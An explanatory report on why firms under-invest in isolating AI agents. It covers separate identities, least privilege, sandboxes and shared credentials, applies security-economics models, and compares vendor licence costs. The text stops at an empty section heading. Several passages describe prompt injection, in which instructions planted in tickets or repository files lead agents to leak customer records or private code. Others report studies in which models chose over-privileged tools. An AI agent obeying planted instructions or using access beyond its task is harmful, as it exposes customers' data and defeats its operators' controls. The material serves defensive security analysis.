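# Economic pressures against isolation in enterprise AI agent deployments

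## What isolating an AI agent involves

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence from a human user. Companies use agents to answer support requests, handle purchasing, write and deploy software, and watch for security alerts. These tasks require access to other systems, and the company has to decide how much of that access its agents will share. It can isolate them by giving each agent its own identity, narrow permissions and a separate place to run, so that a fault in one does not spread to the rest. Or it can let several agents use the same accounts, servers and broad permissions. Government security agencies recommend isolation, but sharing usually takes less work to set up and can cost less.

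The example firm, an invented company, has 1,000 employees and 50 agents. It could give each agent its own identity, or it could use 5 shared identities with ten agents on each. One of the agents, a support agent, handles customer messages using a customer database, an email system and the firm's source code repository.

### How an agent handles a task

A customer writes that the firm has billed her twice and that the export button crashes the app. The program that runs the agent sends the language model her message and a list of the tools it may use. The model answers with a structured request, such as one to fetch the record for her account number. The model cannot open the database itself, so the program makes the call and attaches a credential (a password, API key, token or certificate) that proves to the database who is calling. The database checks the credential and returns the record,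 and the program passes the record to the model, which picks the next step. The model then looks in the repository for the code behind the export button, files a bug report there, and answers the customer through the email system.

The agent often reaches such systems through an MCP server, which offers agents tools or data using the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. The protocol relies on OAuth, an existing standard for issuing access tokens, to decide what an agent may do, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026).

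The database, the email system and the repository each receive a credential and a request, but not the reasoning behind the request, so they will carry out a bad request if the credential permits it. The model may make one because it misreads the task, or because an attacker has planted instructions in text that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an email inbox the agent has permission to read can also be a source of hostile instructions. For a support agent, nearly every ticket comes from a stranger. The researchers conclude that the model should only propose actions, and that something outside the model should decide whether to allow them.

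### A separate identity

An identity here is an entry in the company's directory, to which administrators attach permissions. Ordinary programs have long had service accounts, accounts that belong to a program and not to a person. Cloud providers now offer a version for agents. In Foundry, its platform for building them, Microsoft describes four steps behind a tool call:

1. The platform proves to the directory that it may act for a "blueprint", the parent record from which a class of agents gets its identities.
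2. The directory issues a token that names the individual agent.
3. The platform trades this token for another that works only with the target system, such as a storage service.
4. The target system checks the token and the agent's assigned roles, then grants or refuses the request.

If the support agent has its own identity, the database logs its actions under that identity, and an administrator can switch it off without affecting the other 49 agents. The other controls also depend on identity, because permissions have to be assigned to one. But an identity alone does not restrain the agent, since, as Surapani and colleagues write, "a well-identified agent can still misuse valid authority".

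Separate identities can also leave agents exposed to the same credential theft. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), the blueprint in Microsoft's directory holds the authentication credentials, while the agent identity holds the permissions. Anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials may therefore gain every agent identity beneath it. If the example firm placed all 50 identities under one blueprint, its logs would show 50 names, but a single theft could compromise all of them.

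The standards are not settled either. In its paper, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to tie that identity to the human behind the agent. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

### Narrow permissions

Least privilege is the rule that a program holds only the permissions its task needs, and an agent that holds more is overprivileged. Microsoft advises developers to apply the rule to each tool, for example by letting an email tool draft messages but send them only after the user approves, a ticket tool create tickets but not administer the ticketing system, and a customer-record tool write only to certain fields. Similarly, the example firm's support agent could read customer records without changing them and file bug reports without access to code. A planted instruction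 to delete the customer table would then fail because the database would reject the command.

An agent can still misuse the permissions it has. Surapani and colleagues observe that an OAuth permission such as "email.send" does not specify a recipient or a purpose. An agent that may read customer records and send email can therefore mail those records to a stranger, though each permission looks harmless alone. Having a person approve each message would close much of that gap, but it takes time, and people who approve hundreds of messages stop reading them.

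The team also has to know what the task needs. Booth and colleagues list among their open questions how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. For example, the double billing might lead the support agent to a payment log that no one thought of. If the team grants too little access, the agent fails visibly and someone complains, whereas an unused permission produces no error. That difference alone leads teams to grant broader permissions over time.

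Some newer designs try to stop permissions from growing as agents pass work to one another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of this work, describes tokens that a holder can narrow but never widen before passing them on. The cryptography guarantees only that permissions do not grow, not that the initial permissions were sensible, and in some designs a model chooses those.

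### A separate runtime

The runtime is the machine, container and processes in which the agent's program runs. The program can use whatever the runtime makes available, including files, internal network connections, and keys stored in environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts). *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this access "ambient authority". An agent that looks tightly restricted in the company's directory can still pick up a powerful key from the server it runs on. The usual remedy is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and processes the agent can reach.

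Goel tested the point with a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a software pipeline. Each of four scenarios ran ten times without protections. In 40% of runs, the agent used the command line when file access would have been enough, and in 90% it followed instructions planted in repository files. Every run was unsafe in the scenario with secrets in environment variables and in another where pipeline scripts sent secrets out. These results are weak evidence of how often this happens in companies, because the samples were small, the model was an older one and the scenarios were built to show the risk. A better model would not remove the inheritance of keys, though, because that is a property of the operating system.

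Sharing a runtime also exposes co-located services, which are agents or tool services that run on the same machine or in the same environment and can affect one another. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case similar to that of the support agent. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent's access to reach account-management functions, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates their environments.

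A sandbox would have made that last move harder, but it would not have stopped the agent from acting on a planted instruction, and it does not control what happens in systems the agent is allowed to call. In one of Goel's scenarios, a development agent runs in a sealed container but can trigger a deployment pipeline. The pipeline runs elsewhere with production credentials, so the agent indirectly gets production access that its container blocks. Similarly, the example firm's support agent reaches the customer database over the network with a valid credential, however well the firm has sealed the agent's own server.

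### Delegated access and own access

An agent with delegated access acts with a human user's permissions, while an agent with own access uses permissions that an administrator grants to it directly. Delegated access fits well when an employee at the example firm asks the support agent to pull up a customer's file, because the agent can open only what that employee could open. Microsoft places customer support assistants in the delegated access class. If a ticket arrives when no employee has signed in, however, the agent has no user's permissions to act with and needs its own. A support agent might well use both types of access.

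Delegated access limits an agent to the user's permissions, which may be broad. Glean, a software company that offers dedicated agent accounts as the alternative, warns that an agent can inherit an executive's entire access when its task needs only a fraction of it. Scheduled jobs can also fail silently when the user's token expires. In Glean's default arrangement, the audit log names the person who triggered the action and gives the agent no separate identity. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, by contrast, describes delegation in which the logs show both the agent and the user.

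Own access has the opposite weakness, because a junior employee can ask a powerful agent for something the employee could not get directly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted intermediary uses its authority for the wrong party. Even so, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) identifies a form of own access as the most likely near-term pattern in companies. This is an enhanced service account with extra fields for the agent's model, provider and version.

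Products differ in whose access an agent uses. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes delegated access as the default and a dedicated identity as an option. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lets a builder connect an agent to other services with the builder's own credentials. This is riskier because the agent then uses the builder's access no matter who is asking, and Microsoft warns that this can overshare data.

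### Static and short-lived credentials

A static credential, typically an API key in a configuration file, stays valid until someone changes or revokes it. Anyone who has it can use it, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief. A short-lived credential covers one task or session and expires on its own. Google Cloud's agent identities use certificates that last 24 hours and renew automatically. Google also ties its access tokens to the certificate, so a copied token should not work elsewhere.

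Expiring credentials protect against theft but do much less against a hijacked agent, which receives a new one whenever the old one runs out. Companies can't always choose them, because some outside services accept only a key. For those services, a company can use a secrets manager, which stores credentials, hands them out and records their use. Google includes one with its agent identities for this reason. Microsoft notes that only some of Foundry's tools accept an agent identity.

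### One credential for ten agents

A shared credential is one that several agents use, or that agents and people both use. Suppose the example firm has chosen five shared identities, and the support agent uses the same static key as nine other agents, including those that send invoices and issue refunds. An attacker hides an instruction in a ticket, and the support agent begins to mail out customer records.

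First, sharing a credential enlarges the blast radius, which is everything that can be damaged or exposed when one credential or agent is misused. If each of the ten agents needs three systems, a separate credential for the support agent opens only three. A shared credential has to open every system that any of the ten needs, which could be as many as 30. Google Cloud gives this as a reason not to share service accounts, because a shared account accumulates access as its applications' needs diverge.

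Then the security team opens the database log and finds only the name of the shared account, so any of the ten agents using it could be responsible. Google's own audit logs likewise record which service account acted but not which application used it. The team can revoke the key at once, but that stops invoices and refunds as well as the leak. Engineers must then install a new key in ten places, and if they have not yet found the agent responsible, they will give it the new key too. If each agent had its own identity, the log would identify the support agent, and one revocation would stop it. Employees would answer tickets by hand while the other 49 agents kept working. The more disruption revoking a key causes, the longer a team will be tempted to wait until it is sure which agent is responsible.

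Shared credentials are easier to guard because there are five secrets instead of 50. If every credential had the same small chance *p* of leaking in a year, the expected number of agents affected would be 50*p* either way (50 × *p* × 1 with separate credentials, 5 × *p* × 10 with shared ones). But a shared key tends to exist in as many copies as it has users. If each copy has a chance *q* of leaking, the firm has 50 copies under both arrangements, and the expected number is 50*q* with separate credentials and roughly 500*q* with shared ones. A secrets manager that reduces the number of loose copies moves the firm back towards the first case. It does not help on the night in question, when the attacker worked through the agent without stealing a key. That attacker can get in through any of the 50 agents, and can then reach three systems if credentials are separate or as many as 30 if they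 are shared.

When agents share credentials, some parties save work and others bear the consequences. The product team builds the agents and is responsible for the launch date, so it gains most of the benefit of skipping the setup work. In Foundry, for example, agents in development share one identity by default, which Microsoft tells customers to treat as "a broader blast radius". An agent that gets its own identity on publication loses the shared one's roles until someone assigns them again. The security team has to work out from the log which of ten agents acted, and decide whether to revoke the key. The software vendor sets the defaults, the licence terms and the kinds of credential its product accepts, which determine much of the work and cost of isolation. The customers whose records were sent out in the email had no part in any of these choices. If the firm is insured against such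 a loss, the insurer pays some of the bill, and it could have asked how many agents used each key before selling the policy.

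## Why a firm may spend too little on isolation

Some sharing of keys and servers makes sense, because beyond a certain point another dollar spent on isolating agents prevents less than a dollar of harm. Sharing credentials therefore does not show that a firm spends too little. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out a model that economists often use to find the right level of spending.

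### How much protection is worth buying

In the model, a firm has one set of information to protect, such as a customer database. If the firm spends nothing more on security, an attack succeeds with probability *v*. Spending *z* dollars lowers that probability to *S*(*z*, *v*). *L* is the money the firm would lose in a breach, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The firm chooses *z* to maximise

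[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

which is the expected loss it avoids minus the amount it pays. Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, so the firm should stop when the last dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb prove, for two families of breach function, that the best level of security spending, *z*, is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of *vL*, the expected loss with no spending. The two families are *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α > 0 and β ≥ 1 measure how much protection a dollar buys. They also assume that the firm cares only about average outcomes, that the loss would not be catastrophic, and that new security has no fixed costs.

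That last assumption fits isolation badly. A company without a secrets manager has to install one before it can use it for even a single agent. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost raises total spending as a share of the expected loss, and that if the fixed cost is large enough, the best choice is to spend nothing.

Later work has extended the 37% rule and limited it. *SECAdvisor* (2023), a paper about a security planning tool, describes a proof that the rule holds for breach functions whose logarithm is convex, and mentions a counterexample. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also weighs costs and gains. In that model, the defender's best spending can be as high as the whole potential loss, and the Gordon–Loeb figures are generally too low. The 37% figure is therefore a poor budget rule for AI agents, whose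 attackers can choose the easiest target.

Isolation also differs somewhat from the spending in the model, because much of its effect is on the size of the loss rather than its probability. A separate credential does not make the support agent less likely to obey a planted instruction, but it can reduce the number of systems the agent exposes from 30 to three. The algebra still works because the firm in the model cares only about probability multiplied by loss, so *S* × *L* can be read as the expected loss that remains after the spending, whether the probability or the size of the loss has fallen.

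Suppose that *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1), with *v* = 0.3, *L* = $2 million and α = 0.00001. These inputs are hypothetical. With them, the firm expects to lose $600,000 if it spends nothing, and the first $100,000 it spends halves the chance of a breach. The last dollar spent avoids one dollar of expected loss when *v*α*L*/(α*z* + 1)² = 1, which gives *z* = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1)/α. Here *v*α*L* is 6, so the firm should spend (2.449 − 1)/0.00001, or about $145,000.

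Now suppose the firm bears only half of the loss and other people bear the rest. For the firm, *L* is then $1 million, *v*α*L* is 3, and the best spending falls to about $73,000.

| | Firm bears the whole loss | Firm bears half the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | $144,949 | $73,205 |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| Expected loss to the firm | $244,949 | $173,205 |
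| Expected loss to others | $0 | $173,205 |
| Spending plus all expected losses | $389,898 | $419,615 |

A firm that bears half the loss saves about $21,000 on balance by spending the smaller amount on isolation instead of the larger one. That choice raises the expected loss for those who bear the other half by about $51,000, so the total cost is about $30,000 higher. If the firm bore a sixth of the loss or less, it would spend nothing on isolation.

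A firm that bears the whole loss but underestimates it by half would also spend $73,000. Better information would be enough to correct that mistake, because the firm itself pays for it. Gordon and Loeb concede that no simple procedure exists for finding the probabilities, so such mistakes are easy to make. A frightened firm could just as easily overestimate the loss and spend too much.

### Losses that fall on others

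Gordon and Loeb count only the firm's own losses in *L*, so their optimal level of spending ignores harm to anyone else. If the example firm's support agent mails out customer records, the firm pays for the investigation and loses some sales. The customers have to deal with any fraud that follows, which adds to *L* only if it also costs the firm money. Lawsuits and fines shift part of the customers' cost to the firm, though insurance may cover some of what the firm owes.

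The benefit a firm gets from spending on security also depends on the security of others. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study this in *Interdependent Security*, using airlines that decide whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bag that arrives from an airline that does not. In their numerical example with two airlines, screening costs 185 and a loss costs 1,000. An airline's own unscreened bags cause a loss with probability 0.2, and bags from a partner that does not screen cause one with probability 0.1.

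If the other airline screens, an airline can pay 185 for screening or accept an expected loss of 200, so it screens. If the other airline does not screen, screening brings the total expected cost to 285 (185 plus 100 from the other airline's bags), while not screening costs 280, so it does not screen. Either both screen or neither does, and in each case neither airline gains by changing its choice alone, although both would prefer paying 185 to expecting a loss of 280.

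This happens when screening costs between 180 and 200. If one airline can convince the other that it will screen, the other will screen too. When the cost is between 200 and 280, a promise isn't enough, because each airline would rather not screen regardless of what the other does. Both would still gain from a rule requiring them to screen.

The problem is worse on a computer network because an intruder who gets into one unprotected computer can go on to many others, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. In Kunreuther and Heal's model of a network, the owner of a machine connected to *n* − 1 unprotected machines buys protection only if it costs less than *pL*(1 − *q*)^(*n*−1), where *p* is the chance of a direct infection and *q* the chance of catching one from another machine. With the airline numbers, an owner would pay up to 180 on a network of two machines, about 77 on a network of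 ten, and about 1 on a network of fifty. With the same risks, each of ten airlines would still pay up to about 181.

At the example firm, the ten product teams whose agents share a key are in a similar position to the computer owners. Even if the support team makes its agent better at spotting planted instructions, an attacker can still get the customer records through the invoice agent.

Giving the support agent its own credential is a different kind of protection, because someone who hijacks the invoice agent then can't act as the support agent. Kunreuther and Heal discuss vaccination, which also protects against infection from others. A person gains most from a vaccine when few other people have had it, so carelessness among the other teams could give the support team more reason to isolate. But if the key the other nine agents use still opens the customer table, the support team has isolated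 its agent without protecting its data. The more data the agents share, the more the teams' situation resembles the computer network.

Management can solve much of this within a single firm by making every team isolate its agents at the same time. The penalty for not isolating may not need to be large. In the two-airline example, a fine of just over 5 makes screening worthwhile for an airline even if its partner does not screen. If screening cost 250, the fine would have to be more than 70.

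### Security that is hard to see

Companies often buy agents from vendors, and a buyer usually cannot tell how well a vendor has isolated them. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the economics of used cars to software security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for a good one, so sellers of good cars leave the market. Similarly, a software vendor that spends money on security its buyers cannot see has higher costs than its rivals and cannot charge more.

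Suppose two vendors demonstrate support agents to the example firm, and only one runs each customer's agent in its own sandbox. Both agents answer the test tickets equally well. The firm may be able to count the identities each product uses in the firm's directory, but it can't see how a vendor separates customers on the vendor's servers. It will probably choose the cheaper product, and the difference in isolation may not show until there is an incident.

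Managers face a similar difficulty with their own staff. They can see whether the product team launched the support agent on time, but not the breaches that isolation would have prevented, so they tend to reward speed. Gordon and Loeb leave conflicts of interest between senior management and the security chief out of their model, but their formula suggests how large the effect could be. With the inputs above, a team that expects to bear a sixth or less of the firm's loss would spend nothing on protection, even though the firm should spend $145,000.

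### Why employees end up with too much access

Refusing access can also stop people from working. Zhao and Johnson (2010) model this problem using game theory in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*. An employee who has to wait for permission may miss a chance to make the firm money. Managers know this and give people more access than their jobs require, which Zhao and Johnson call overentitlement. *A Longer Leash*, an article from Johnson's business school, Tuck, cites a 2008 study of an investment bank where between 50 and 90 percent of employees had too much access.

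Zhao and Johnson propose giving each employee a base level of access and letting them escalate, or open further data, when a task calls for it, without a slow approval process. The firm later audits these escalations and penalises people who abused them. An employee can open a file at once if they need it to close a sale, but risks a penalty for opening it out of curiosity.

Suppose a forbidden look at a file is worth $100 to an employee, and the firm audits one escalation in twenty. A penalty of more than $2,000 makes the look not worth the risk, because the expected penalty is then more than $100. The firm could deter the employee equally well by auditing more often and penalising less.

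Zhao and Johnson find that an escalation policy can control both excessive and insufficient access. The firm can benefit from giving employees somewhat more access than they need, because it then spends less on control. Zhao and Johnson caution against using escalation for a firm's most sensitive information, where an audit afterward may come too late.

### When the access holder is an agent

The first half of this argument applies to AI agents with little change. An agent with too little access fails visibly, so the team that deploys it has the same reason as a manager at the bank to grant access generously.

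The remedy is harder to transfer to agents because it depends on self-interest. As Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) write in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, "an agent has no fear of audit". It has no salary or career to lose. Developers can train a model to prefer weaker permissions, but that shapes its behaviour in advance without giving it a penalty to fear.

*Towards a Game Theoretic Authorisation Model* distinguishes benevolent, malicious, selfish and inadvertent users. A penalty mainly influences selfish users, who weigh the risk of it against what they would gain. An agent that misreads a ticket is more like an inadvertent user. An agent that obeys an attacker's planted instruction acts as a malicious user would, and the attacker has no reason to care what happens to the agent.

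Audits are also less useful. If ten agents use the same key, the log cannot show which one escalated its privileges. An agent can also copy a table in seconds, before the firm has time to respond.

The firm could still penalise people, for example by charging the product team for any harm its agents did with escalated access. The team would then have a reason to keep that access narrow. This would restore the incentive in Zhao and Johnson's model, but only to the extent that the team can predict and control what its agents do.

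Parkinson and colleagues replace the threat of punishment with a budget that software enforces. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can lease more for a limited time. Stronger permissions use up the budget faster, and when it runs out, the agent loses all its leased permissions. The security team also bans some combinations of access regardless of how much budget remains.

A simulated coding agent with a budget of 600 units illustrates the idea. To repair a failing build, it reads the code first and then holds write access for six minutes, which uses 93 units in total. Requesting 20 minutes of read and write access at the start would have used 240.

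Later the agent reads a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. It gains access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out, so the budget limits how much it can read. The outright ban, not the budget, stops it from publishing the code. This supports Zhao and Johnson's warning about the most sensitive data, although Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to make the design easy to follow.

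The budget works only if the agent gets all of its access through the system that issues the leases. If someone has left a powerful key on the agent's server, the agent can use it to bypass the budget. A firm would therefore need a fair amount of isolation before it could rely on such a scheme.

Agents might also choose weaker tools if they could see how much power each tool has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They gave eight language models 544 tasks, each with six tools. All six tools could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. For example, to change an employee's manager, a model could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. Each of the three weaker tools failed the first time the model called it and worked the second time.

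The researchers then labeled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Premature use of the powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points on the models that already had a measurable problem. Labels about response times, which were unrelated to privilege, did not have this effect. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed.

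Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. In the best case, the share of tasks that a model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In nearly half the tasks, the model still failed or used a powerful tool, so a firm could not rely on labels and instructions alone. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may respond differently.

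### When sharing is the better choice

Security rules also demand effort, often from people who did not write them. Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that computer users are right to ignore much of the security advice they receive, though experts tend to call them lazy for choosing weak passwords or clicking past warnings. According to Herley, the effort of following the advice far outweighs the direct losses it prevents, which are small on average.

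The same can be true of controls on agents. Suppose the example firm's support agent sends 200 emails a day, and an employee who costs $40 an hour spends 30 seconds approving each one. The approvals cost about $17,000 over a year of 250 working days. If they prevent less than that in expected harm each year, the firm should drop them.

A security team that is held responsible for breaches but not for late launches may ask for such controls anyway, and a product team may resist controls that are worth having. Herley's argument is weaker when a precaution protects someone other than the person who skips it. A product team that finds separate credentials tiresome, for example, is weighing its own effort against a loss that would fall mostly on customers.

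Sharing a key is also reasonable when agents are nearly identical. If ten copies of one agent only read the firm's public product manuals, a thief gains the same access from one key as from ten. Separate keys would make the log clearer and revocation easier, but those benefits may not be worth the work.

In the second of Gordon and Loeb's two families, highly vulnerable information can be too expensive to be worth protecting. With α = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if the chance of a successful attack is below about 10% or above about 70%. A support agent that reads messages from strangers all day might be in the upper range. That would be a reason not to spend more on filters for planted instructions, but it does not apply to a control that limits the damage when an instruction gets through.

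### How to tell efficient sharing from underinvestment

The most direct evidence would be the cost of isolating a group of agents and the resulting reduction in everyone's expected losses. Suppose that isolating the example firm's agents would cost $60,000 a year and prevent $100,000 of expected losses, of which the firm would have borne $40,000. The firm saves $20,000 a year by sharing, but the firm and its customers together are $40,000 worse off. If isolation prevented only $50,000 of losses across the firm and its customers, sharing would be efficient.

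A survey that counts shared credentials can't distinguish these two cases, because sharing is common in both. Evidence that firms isolate more when isolation becomes cheaper can't distinguish them either, because a firm that ignores its customers' losses will also isolate more when the price falls.

Knowing which agents share would be more useful. If firms share for good reasons, sharing should be common among similar agents that handle harmless data and rare among agents that can issue refunds or read customer records. If sharing were just as common among the riskier agents, that would suggest no one had weighed the risk.

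Researchers could also study what happens when a firm starts charging product teams for incidents. If the teams then begin to isolate their agents, although neither prices nor threats have changed, their earlier sharing was probably good for them but bad for the firm. If a firm that already bore the full cost of incidents isolates its agents only after a breach, it more likely underestimated the risk, though it may instead be overreacting to the breach.

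## What separate identities cost under current prices and licences

Some software vendors charge for every identity that connects to their product, so a company whose agents have separate identities pays more than one whose agents share them. Others charge for employees, stored secrets or server time, so an extra identity adds little or nothing to the bill. Many vendors publish their prices and counting rules, so this part of the cost of isolation is fairly easy to check. Price lists show how much a company could save by sharing identities, but they don't show how many companies share them to save money.

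### How Vault counts clients

Vault is a secrets manager from HashiCorp, which IBM owns. An agent logs in to Vault and collects the credentials it needs for other systems. In its April 2026 price list, IBM charged $72.92 a month for each client of the hosted version. Customers also pay by the hour for the cluster of servers that runs Vault. A small production cluster costs roughly $1,150 to $1,350 a month.

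HashiCorp's *Pricing Definitions* defines a client as a unique application, service or user that logs in during the month. Vault counts each client once, however often it logs in, so an agent that runs once a month costs as much as one that runs all day. HashiCorp's *Client count FAQ* gives a yearly count instead for customers who run Vault on their own servers.

Vault identifies a client by its login. With AppRole, a login method for programs, all programs that present the same role ID count as one client. The example firm therefore pays for one client if ten of its agents share a role ID, and for ten if each agent has its own. HashiCorp's *Clients and entities* tells customers to share a role ID only among copies of the same service, but different agents that share one are still counted as one client.

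Zamora Carreras, a HashiCorp engineer, writes in *How to size and estimate Vault clients in a new deployment* that customers "very often" group programs that need the same secrets under a single account. Grouping lowers the bill but has the usual drawbacks of a shared credential. This is the most direct evidence that per-identity prices encourage sharing. It is, however, one engineer's impression, without a count, and grouping also saves setup work, so price may not be the main reason. But HashiCorp earns less when customers do this, so its engineer had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

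Other Vault settings involve the same choice. A company can give every job in a software pipeline its own identity and pay for each, or use one identity for the whole organisation. It can also set up logins separately in each namespace, a walled-off area within Vault. Zamora Carreras acknowledges the security appeal of this but advises setting up common logins once at a higher level, because Vault may otherwise count the same client several times.

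Even narrow permissions can raise the bill. Vault distinguishes tokens with no identity attached partly by their permissions, so ten agents with identical broad permissions can count as one client, while ten with permissions fitted to their tasks count as ten. In *How Vault Enterprise derives client identity for billing*, a Vault user who ran unofficial tests on version 1.21.1 reported a larger saving. Hundreds of programs can count as a single client if one account has the right to create tokens for others. The user warned that this arrangement makes it harder to see who is using Vault.

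The counting rule also affects the cost of limiting an agent's identity to a single task, an option NIST has asked about. If the example firm created a new identity for each of 100 tasks in a month, it would owe $7,292. Keeping one identity and using a new short-lived credential for each task would cost $72.92, because the fee does not depend on the number of credentials.

### Vault's newer features for agents

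Vault Enterprise 2.1 added a registry for agents. Before a registered agent can use the new features, an administrator must link it to an entity, which is Vault's record of an identity. HashiCorp's *Agent registry* describes a strict one-to-one match between registered agents and entities. HashiCorp extended agent support to the hosted Essentials and Standard editions in autumn 2026, according to its *HCP Vault Dedicated changelog*. Both editions charge per client, and HashiCorp's registry documentation has no separate billing rule for agents, so 50 registered agents would count as 50 clients under the ordinary rule.

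Registration gives the firm more control over delegated access. When an agent acts for an employee, Vault allows a request only if both the employee's permissions and a separate ceiling set for the agent permit it. An agent working for an executive would therefore not inherit all of the executive's access. The example firm could avoid the extra fees by leaving ten agents on one ordinary role, but it would lose this control.

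Some newer contracts don't charge by client. HashiCorp's *IBM Vault 2.0 adds UI enhancements and improved reporting visibility* lists other billing units, including the number of secrets stored and credential units issued. According to HashiCorp's *License utilization metrics*, Vault adjusts some of these counts for how long a credential lasts, and also counts roles for databases and cloud services. An extra login would add nothing to such a bill, but a separate database role for each agent could. IBM's April price list gives only the per-client price, so we can't tell from it whether isolation is cheaper under these contracts.

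### Infisical and GitHub

Infisical, a competing secrets manager, charges per identity and counts people and machines alike. In August 2026 its free plan covered five identities, and its Pro plan cost $20 per identity a month with annual billing, or $23 without. A firm with one administrator and four shared agent identities could use the free plan. If it added a fifth agent identity, it would need the Pro plan for all six, which would cost $120 a month with annual billing.

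Short-lived credentials could cost even more. In March 2026, Infisical offered dynamic secrets, which are credentials created on demand, in a plan that started at $40 per identity. A company that wanted both separate identities and dynamic secrets therefore paid twice the Pro rate for each identity. Infisical's core software is free to run on a company's own servers but does not include dynamic secrets.

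GitHub, a service that stores source code, has two ways to give a program its own identity, and the better-isolated one is cheaper. A company can create a machine user, an ordinary account that a program uses, and pay for an Enterprise seat for each one. Alternatively, it can register the program as a GitHub App, which comes with a bot account that takes no seat. An App can have narrower permissions, such as access to bug reports without access to code. Its installation tokens expire after an hour, and the bot has no password to steal.

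Companies have not always been able to give a program its own identity, even if they were willing to pay for one. Until August 2026, a program that read an enterprise's billing data through GitHub's API had to use the personal token of an owner or billing manager, according to GitHub (2026). The program stopped working when that person left or changed roles.

Charging for seats does have one security benefit, because it can draw attention to forgotten machine accounts. GitHub's *People who consume a license in an organization* explains that dormant users still count towards the bill. If the example firm retires an agent but forgets its machine account, it keeps paying, and someone in finance may ask why. Microsoft's *License Usage Stats in Machine and Peripheral Devices*, a training page for GitHub administrators, recommends regular audits of machine accounts to save money and reduce risk.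 Checking the bill won't reveal an abandoned App, because it costs nothing.

### The example firm's bill

Toolradar's *GitHub Pricing 2026* (2026) lists the Enterprise seat price as $21 a month in November 2026, the same as on GitHub's price page in 2024. If all 50 of the example firm's agents needed each product, the monthly bills would be as follows.

| Product and price | 50 separate identities | 5 shared identities | Difference per year |
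|---|---|---|---|
| Vault, $72.92 per client | $3,646 | $365 | $39,377 |
| Infisical Pro, $20 per identity | $1,000 | $100 | $10,800 |
| GitHub Enterprise, $21 per machine user | $1,050 | $105 | $11,340 |
| GitHub Apps, no seat fee | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The Vault figures leave out the cluster fee, which is the same in both cases if a small cluster is enough. Few firms would buy both Vault and Infisical, so the differences should not be added together.

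A firm with 1,000 employees can afford $39,377 a year, but that is a large share of what it might sensibly spend on protecting its agents. In the earlier worked example, a firm that bore half of its losses would do best to spend about $73,000. Vault's fees for separate identities would take more than half of that, before any work on setting permissions. For a product team, the next agent would cost $875 a year with its own Vault identity and nothing extra on an existing role.

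### Discounts and labour

Many companies pay less than the list price. CostBench's *All HashiCorp Vault Plans & Pricing* (2026) reports that buyers of the self-managed version commonly negotiate discounts of 28% to 74%. If the example firm got the same discounts on its hosted clients, the difference would fall to between about $10,200 and $28,400 a year. This range is only a rough guide because the discounts come from user reports. Vendr, which helps businesses buy software, reports that customers with 25 or more seats on GitHub's cheaper Team plan commonly get 10% to 20% off.

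A larger order does not always lower the price per client. *Vault Cloud Pricing Matrix (SaaS / Managed)*, a document on the British government's purchasing marketplace, lists 100 clients at $99,960 a year and 500 at exactly five times as much, which is about $83 per client a month in both cases. A negotiated discount that applies equally to all clients would still leave 50 clients ten times as expensive as five.

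Buyers can also negotiate over their client count. Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, says well-prepared buyers remove 30% to 50% of the count as duplicates before they sign. Some of these are real duplicates, such as an employee whom Vault counts twice because she logs in by two methods, and merging them does no harm. But merging ten agents into one identity also lowers the count, and a negotiator trying to cut the bill may not know how that differs from removing real duplicates.

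The firm also has to pay people to create the identities, choose their permissions and review them later. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, this work costs less than Vault's list price of $875 a year unless each additional identity takes more than 8.75 hours a year. With a 74% discount, the threshold would fall to a little over two hours.

Labour costs should fall with practice, but the licence fee for the fiftieth agent is the same as for the first. Zamora Carreras recommends a standard script for adding new applications to Vault, and once the firm has one, the fiftieth agent should take much less time to add.

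Based on a single source, CostBench also estimates that the engineering time needed to run Vault costs $15,000 to $40,000 a year. The firm would need most of that work whether it had five identities or 50, so the cost is more a reason to do without Vault than to share identities within it.

### Why the fee can lead to too little isolation

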